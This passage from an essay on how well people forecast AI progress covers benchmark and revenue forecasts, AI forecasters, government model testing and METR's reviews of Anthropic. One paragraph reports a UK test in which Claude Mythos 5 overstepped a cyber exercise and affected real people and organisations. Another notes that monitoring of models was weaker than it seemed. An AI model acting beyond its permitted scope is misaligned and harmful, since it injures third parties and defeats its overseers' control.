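| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The last question uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The measure rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's medians, collected between 20 April and 11 May. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, METR had tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so in under three weeks AI made most of the progress that experts expected for the rest of the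 year. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of the year and thought in October that this was on track.

All of these forecasts were too low, or look likely to be. But Todd chose which ones to discuss, and he had argued since early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030.

AI Digest's respondents correctly forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd made a forecast months after they did, for a date a year later than theirs, but predicted only 32%, and most of the panel predicted less. The AI Digest group's enthusiasm for AI may have helped, although accuracy within the group did not vary with enthusiasm.

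Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he put his forecasts about halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also misjudged how scores rise. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every half-year gives a forecast of 10% after another 18 months, while doubling it every half-year gives 32%. Doubling can't continue past 100%, but it's the better guide while scores are low.

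Forecasters with good records also made this mistake. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in AI Digest's survey, reviewed predictions made in January in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time already seemed clearly too conservative.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, and the large prediction markets also have many questions on AI, but nobody seems to have published a score for the AI questions alone. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Because the questions covered everything from elections to prices, good overall calibration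 could easily hide a consistent error about AI.

### Test scores and the economy

Test scores are easy to check, but governments care more about AI's effects on jobs, incomes and security. Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench are much tidier than real research, with quick feedback and little parallel work. AI could therefore score as well on tests as forecast and still change the economy more slowly than forecasters expect.

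AI companies' revenue has not followed that pattern. AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct one would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion at most. According to Todd, superforecasters then expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. (The total depends on how companies count sales through partners. But Fortune reported in December that OpenAI was at about $50 billion, and Anthropic was already at around $65 billion in September, so the forecast was too low either way.)

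Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has had none. They were right, but this was easy to predict because national economies rarely change much in 18 months. AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

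The clearest errors in the other direction come from famous people. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions and had settled five by September. One came true, the Olympiad gold medal. The other four were too optimistic about AI:

- It would make radiologists obsolete.
- It would write 90% of code by 2025.
- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
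- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

Three of the four failures were about work, which fits the idea that people overestimate how fast the economy adopts AI. But five predictions is a tiny sample, and the site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing ones. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. In his view, it would have worked well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

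### What 2026 did to the forecasts

Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an important unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, in September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, although formal validation could take several years. Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the problems, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

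LEAP's experts were less far off. In 2025, their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the prize problems, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.86.

Progress on reasoning tests was just as fast. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve every environment in the newly released test of the same name, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026). A test that lasts only eight months is of little use for forecasts several years ahead. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant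 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The group was assessing its own forecast, but few other published AI forecasts come as close to what has happened.

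In November the group shortened its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This means that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before November, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

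Their main reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times as fast. The estimate is rough and covers only one company, so forecasts that moved by a year or more because of it could easily move back.

Other forecasters still expect much slower progress, although they differ in how they define artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most human work. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog gave Metaculus's median date for AGI as February 2033 on 4 September 2026. In LEAP's spring survey, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly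 non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist by 2100. Their median date of 2050 assumed that it would, so the two figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The experts were also forecasting whether most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as whether it will exist. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had already revised its report on an earlier question after critics objected to how it presented a similar forecast of panellists' opinions.

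None of these dates has arrived, so none is evidence of accuracy. The recent agreement that AGI will come sooner isn't evidence of accuracy either. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that almost everyone who published a revision in 2025 moved their date later, while everyone who did so in the first months of 2026 moved it earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved theirs more than a year earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Forecasters who use all their evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next, so long runs of revisions in one direction suggest that many forecasters react too slowly to the latest news or copy one another.

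### AI systems as forecasters

While people were underestimating AI progress, AI models were getting closer to human accuracy at forecasting. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested twelve models on 464 Metaculus questions from 2024. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135, but expert forecasters were significantly more accurate. o3 did worse on science and technology (0.149) than on politics (0.120), though the science and technology questions may have been harder.

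Around that time, the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen thought it would need one or two. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, described the disagreement in October 2025. Superforecasters then still had a modest lead over AI on the researchers' test, ForecastBench. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

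A few months later, superforecasters' lead over LLMs was 0.017 Brier points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend and projected parity in November 2026. Parity seems to have come sooner. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on the market questions.

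Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute compares the newest AI with an old human score on different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound, and the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that forecasters on ForecastBench see the current market price when they answer market questions. By August, 527 forecasters had taken part. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than if they had repeated that price, and none clearly did better. A high rank on these questions may therefore reflect little more than staying close to the market price.

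Metaculus avoids both problems by giving AI systems and a team of ten paid experts, its Pros, the same new questions while hiding the Pros' answers. It scores each yes-or-no question by comparing the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened:

Score = 100 × ln(AI team's probability / Pros' probability)

Zero means a tie. If the Pros gave 70% to what happened, a score of −20 means that the AI team gave about 57%.

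| Season | AI team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the score gap between the Pros and the AI systems on 99 shared questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the AI systems had 90 minutes. Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that by summer the gap was far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual Pros still took the top four places, but they held six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

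Open competitions have produced similar results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup in August, while the contest was still running. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems, but had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people. The best systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months.

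Much of the improvement comes from methods that would also help human analysts. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that a single AI model's answers to the same question vary a great deal between runs. Their system therefore has several copies search the news and forecast separately. Another copy looks for the reasons they disagree and checks the facts, and a formula then moves the combined probability further from 50%, because the models' forecasts are too cautious. On 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market, the system did slightly worse than the market price, but an average of the two did better than the price alone, so the system's forecasts evidently reflected something that traders had missed.

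AI matches people on questions about the next few months, but this doesn't show that it can forecast technology ten years ahead, which nobody has a good record of doing. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the open problems, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Governments routinely ask such questions because they want to know what effects their own decisions would have.

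AI forecasters could also make it much easier to measure how much classified information improves forecasts. An agency could give one copy of a model only open sources, give another the same sources plus classified files, and compare their scores. The copies would have the same skill, effort and method, and neither would remember the other's work. The gap between their scores would also vary less from question to question than the gap between two people's scores. If the standard deviation of the difference in Brier scores were 0.10, instead of the 0.25 assumed earlier for human forecasters, detecting an average advantage of 0.03 would take about 87 questions instead of about 540.

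The questions would have to be new, because a model's training data would already include the date of the Soviet Union's first atomic test. Alur and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to stop later information from leaking into tests on past events. The agency would also need to trust the model with its files. No government appears to have published such a comparison.

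## Does official or inside access help to forecast AI?

Companies hold most of the secrets that matter for forecasting AI, whereas governments held the ones that mattered most for forecasting Soviet missiles. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google know how their unreleased models perform, how much computing power the next ones will use and which research ideas have failed. Governments see part of this when companies show it to them, and their own spying is more likely to cover foreign programmes. Officials therefore don't necessarily know more about AI than outsiders do.

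### Who can see what

| Group | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company's staff | Their own unreleased models, training results and plans | Rival companies' models |
| Government testing bodies | Models shortly before release, sometimes with safeguards off | The research plans behind the models |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the company agrees to show them | Anything the company refuses to show |
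| Intelligence agencies | Some foreign work on AI and chips | Work that foreign companies hide successfully |

The American testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains that CAISI can evaluate these companies' models before and after release. Companies may also supply versions with fewer safeguards or none, which lets testers measure abilities that the safeguards would otherwise block. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the government since 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that they renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's plans.

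Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that all five major American developers now take part in the government's testing programme. But participation is voluntary, and a programme focused on pre-release testing may miss models that companies choose not to release.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The institute ran the test 43 times with the model's usual safeguards against hacking off and internet access on. In nine runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Members of the public would have had little chance of discovering this, because they use models with the safeguards on. Once the institute published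 its findings in August, any forecaster could use them.

Both bodies mainly learn what a finished model can do. This helps forecast the next few months but is little help in predicting how quickly the company will produce a better model.

### Three official claims about China

Few official statements on AI are precise enough to score. ODNI's annual threat assessment, for example, mostly describes AI in terms that no later event could disprove. Three claims that American officials made in 2025 are more precise, but none is a declassified forecast, and it isn't clear how much any of them relied on intelligence.

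| Date | Official claim | How it compares with open evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Huawei can make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 | Probably too low |
| June 2025 | Chinese AI models are 3–6 months behind American ones | About right on public tests, too short on private ones |
| December 2025 | Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performs as well as Nvidia's NVL72 | Plausible, but the Huawei system uses five times as many chips |

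Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei's advanced AI chip capacity for 2025 would be "at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he also warned lawmakers against "a false sense of security".

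Huawei doesn't publish its output. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend chip, the 910C, in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. This implies about 300,000 in 2025, 50% more than Kessler's upper limit. Both figures could be right, because Kessler was describing production capacity and Huawei could also assemble chips from stockpiled parts made in Taiwan.

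By December officials were giving a very different impression of Huawei. President Trump had just approved sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to China. The House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to the Commerce Secretary about press reports explaining the decision. Officials had reportedly found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 matched Nvidia's system, and had also considered an estimate of Huawei's production capacity. Reports at the time put that estimate at a few million 910C chips in 2026.

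Outside estimates were much lower. Feith (2026), a former US official, told a Senate committee that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, expected Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. Feith also estimated that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. At that ratio, the think tank's estimate equals roughly 310,000 to 1.3 million Huawei chips. Final figures for 2026 don't exist yet.

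The June estimate supported the argument that export controls were working, while the December estimate supported the argument that there was little point in withholding Nvidia's chips. The estimates cover different years, and officials may have learned something new in the six months between them. But each estimate suited the policy at the time, much as the Air Force's high missile forecasts suited its budget.

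The claim about CloudMatrix is easier to reconcile with outside estimates. The Huawei system has 384 chips and the Nvidia one has 72. If the two systems perform equally well, each Huawei chip does about 19% as much as an Nvidia chip, which is close to the top of Feith's range. Officials and outsiders could therefore have agreed about the hardware even though one group called Huawei a near-equal and the other called it far behind.

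Swarajya reported that White House adviser David Sacks made the claim about AI models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, so his claim can be compared with public measurements of how far these models trail closed ones, which are available only through the companies that made them. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. An outsider looking at public test scores would have given the same figure as Sacks, and his may have come from those scores.

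Public scores also gave some warning of the most famous surprise from China, DeepSeek's R1 model, which alarmed American investors after its release in January 2025. SemiAnalysis calculates that an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, scored 94.1 on a combined scale in December 2024, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. A spy inside DeepSeek might have learned R1's release date, but V3's public scores already showed that the company was close behind.

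### What METR learned at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether inside access changes people's judgement comes from the evaluation group METR, which assessed Anthropic several times in 2026 with different amounts of access.

| Published | What METR used | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Anthropic's February risk report and some private material | The risk from AI automating research was very low, but the report didn't establish this |
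| June | Mythos 5 itself, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks | The model was roughly in line with the existing trend |
| 20 October | The internal version of Anthropic's August risk report | The risk from misaligned models was probably low, but monitoring was weaker than it had seemed |
| 5 November | The internal report, plus eleven weeks of access to data and staff | The risk from automated research was low, but Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before |

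In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic mostly because of evidence from outside the report: later tests of the model, and the fact that no one had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought too small, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

Private information had little effect in June either. METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Its hardest tasks were too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities, so METR also considered a small amount of private evidence from Anthropic, which supported the same conclusion.

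Inside access made more difference in the October review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the risk that models would pursue aims their developers don't want. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions.

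### Two versions of the same estimate

METR had much better access for its November work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it and held around fifteen interviews between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, but they didn't try the unreleased models.

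*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with the private version that METR could read. Publicly, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

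The public wording was consistent with a central estimate of 1.97 but also with one of 1.3, so a forecaster with access only to the public version could not tell which was closer. The same problem arose with the verbal forecasts in intelligence reports.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

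METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed relied partly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

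The unreleased models helped to distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone looking only at public models could argue that the Mythos models were a single leap and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding the unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

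dprkay (2026), a reader who redrew METR's graph, argued in *dprkay's Shortform* that the data also fit a third possibility, a jump with Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The graph has too few points to show how much of the rise was a jump.

METR had other evidence, but readers can't check most of it. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders might not have reached the same answer even if they had seen all of it.

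### Did insiders see the acceleration coming?

A proper comparison of insiders and outsiders would score both groups on the same questions. Anthropic already forecasts how its future models will perform, so it appears to have half of what is needed. If it recorded those forecasts and asked outsiders for theirs, the results would arrive within months. The evidence from 2026 doesn't allow such a clean comparison.

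Some well-informed outsiders underestimated how much AI progress would speed up. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. About six weeks before METR's findings came out, Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5. If METR's estimate of about two is right, Anthropic was closer. But METR drew its estimate largely from Anthropic's own data, and the estimate covers total acceleration, not only the part due to AI.

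METR guessed that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if so, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74). Even that is well above the top of Greenblatt's range.

Working at an AI company doesn't guarantee a good estimate of how much AI speeds up its work. In informal polls that Brinsa describes, Anthropic staff estimated, on average, that AI had sped up their own work by a factor of about 12. METR gave these polls very little weight, and the staff disagreed on how much of the company's acceleration was due to AI.

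A factor of 12 for staff and two for the company can both be right. Suppose AI makes a fraction *f* of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole process becomes

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/12)

times faster, which equals two when *f* is about 55%. The other 45% might be time spent waiting for a training run, which takes just as long however quickly a researcher writes the code. In this example, even infinitely fast help with the first 55% would speed up the whole process by a factor of only 2.2. An insider who extrapolated from personal experience would badly overestimate future progress unless AI also began to shorten the waiting.

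Mowshowitz objects that nobody should have needed METR's investigation, because people at the leading companies had been warning for some time that progress was accelerating. Many outsiders discounted those warnings, and had reason to, because AI companies benefit when people think their technology is improving fast. The CIA's missile analyst had a similar reason for ignoring the Soviet scientist who gave an accurate launch date for Sputnik. In both cases, insiders had shared what they knew, but listeners didn't know whether to believe them.

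METR's main contribution may therefore have been credibility. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment from the company for the work. Within a week of publication, people who had never seen the private data changed their forecasts or drew new conclusions. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", although the company had written that week only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not read the unredacted report.

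Outsiders can thus get much of the value of secret evidence from a trustworthy summary that includes a number. But if METR misjudged the redacted evidence, everyone who relied on its number shares that mistake, and averaging their forecasts won't remove it.

### How far behind are models that anyone can examine?

An AI company's technical lead doesn't stay secret for long, because the company eventually releases its models and rivals catch up. Researchers can measure part of this without inside access. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The difference was about 8 points on its index of overall ability, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

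Epoch AI's earlier three-month average corresponded to about 7 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Both estimates are close to the four to six months that *How far behind are open models?* found on public tests. The larger lag on private benchmarks is a reason for caution because it suggests that some open-weight models do better on familiar tests than on new problems. A government could get a more reliable measurement by downloading the models and running its own secret tests on them, without having to steal anything.

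Public data can't show the gap between the best models that each country has built. Suppose American companies' unreleased models are three months ahead of their public ones, and Chinese companies' unreleased models are one month ahead of theirs. If Chinese public models are four months behind American ones, the real gap is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months. Staff at a company know how far ahead its own unreleased models are, and an intelligence agency might learn the figure for the other country. An agency that knew both figures could correct the public estimate by two months in this example.

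### How many months of foresight?

Unreleased models may be only a few weeks ahead of public ones. dprkay found two unreleased Anthropic models on METR's graph that had the same dates as public models and scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the recent rate of 29 points a year, that lead equals about three weeks of progress.

The lead could be longer than that. Anthropic may have built much stronger models since METR collected its data, and OpenAI's were not on the graph. A single score may also understate the difference because, as Peter Wildeford points out in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, companies can run their own models with vastly more computing power than customers can afford.

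A simple model shows how quickly such a lead loses its value. Suppose everyone knows the average rate of progress, but actual progress varies randomly and independently from month to month. The variance of a forecast's error is then proportional to the number of months it covers. A forecaster who wants to predict public models *h* months ahead, and has already seen one that is *m* months ahead of the public, has only *h* − *m* months left to predict. The typical error is smaller by

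1 − √((*h* − *m*) / *h*)

| How far ahead the forecast looks | Error reduction with a three-week lead | Error reduction with a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12% | 100% |
| 6 months | 6% | 29% |
| 1 year | 3% | 13% |
| 2 years | 1% | 6% |
| 5 years | under 1% | 3% |

An insider with a three-month lead can know exactly what the public will see in three months, assuming the company releases the model. The same information barely improves a five-year forecast. A testing body that sees models only a few weeks before release has an even shorter lead, so its early access should help it prepare for the next launch but not plan for 2030. Insiders' lead could grow considerably if companies stop releasing their best models.

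The model assumes that everyone already knows the average rate of progress, but inside information about that rate could be worth much more than an early look at one AI model. If 29 points a year is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier rate was about 15 points a year. A forecaster who assumed the old rate would expect 15 points in one year and 30 in two, while one who knew about the acceleration would expect 29 and 58. The difference grows with the length of the forecast instead of fading. This is why evidence about Anthropic's speed moved forecasts by a year or more, while an early look at one model would have moved them by weeks.

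That advantage lasts only as long as the new rate holds. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the acceleration corresponds to 40 to 92 points over two years. Progress could slow if companies run short of computing power or choose to pause, or it could speed up further if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw evidence about some of these possible bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Nobody has yet made the decisions about computing power and pauses in 2028, so inside access can't reveal them.
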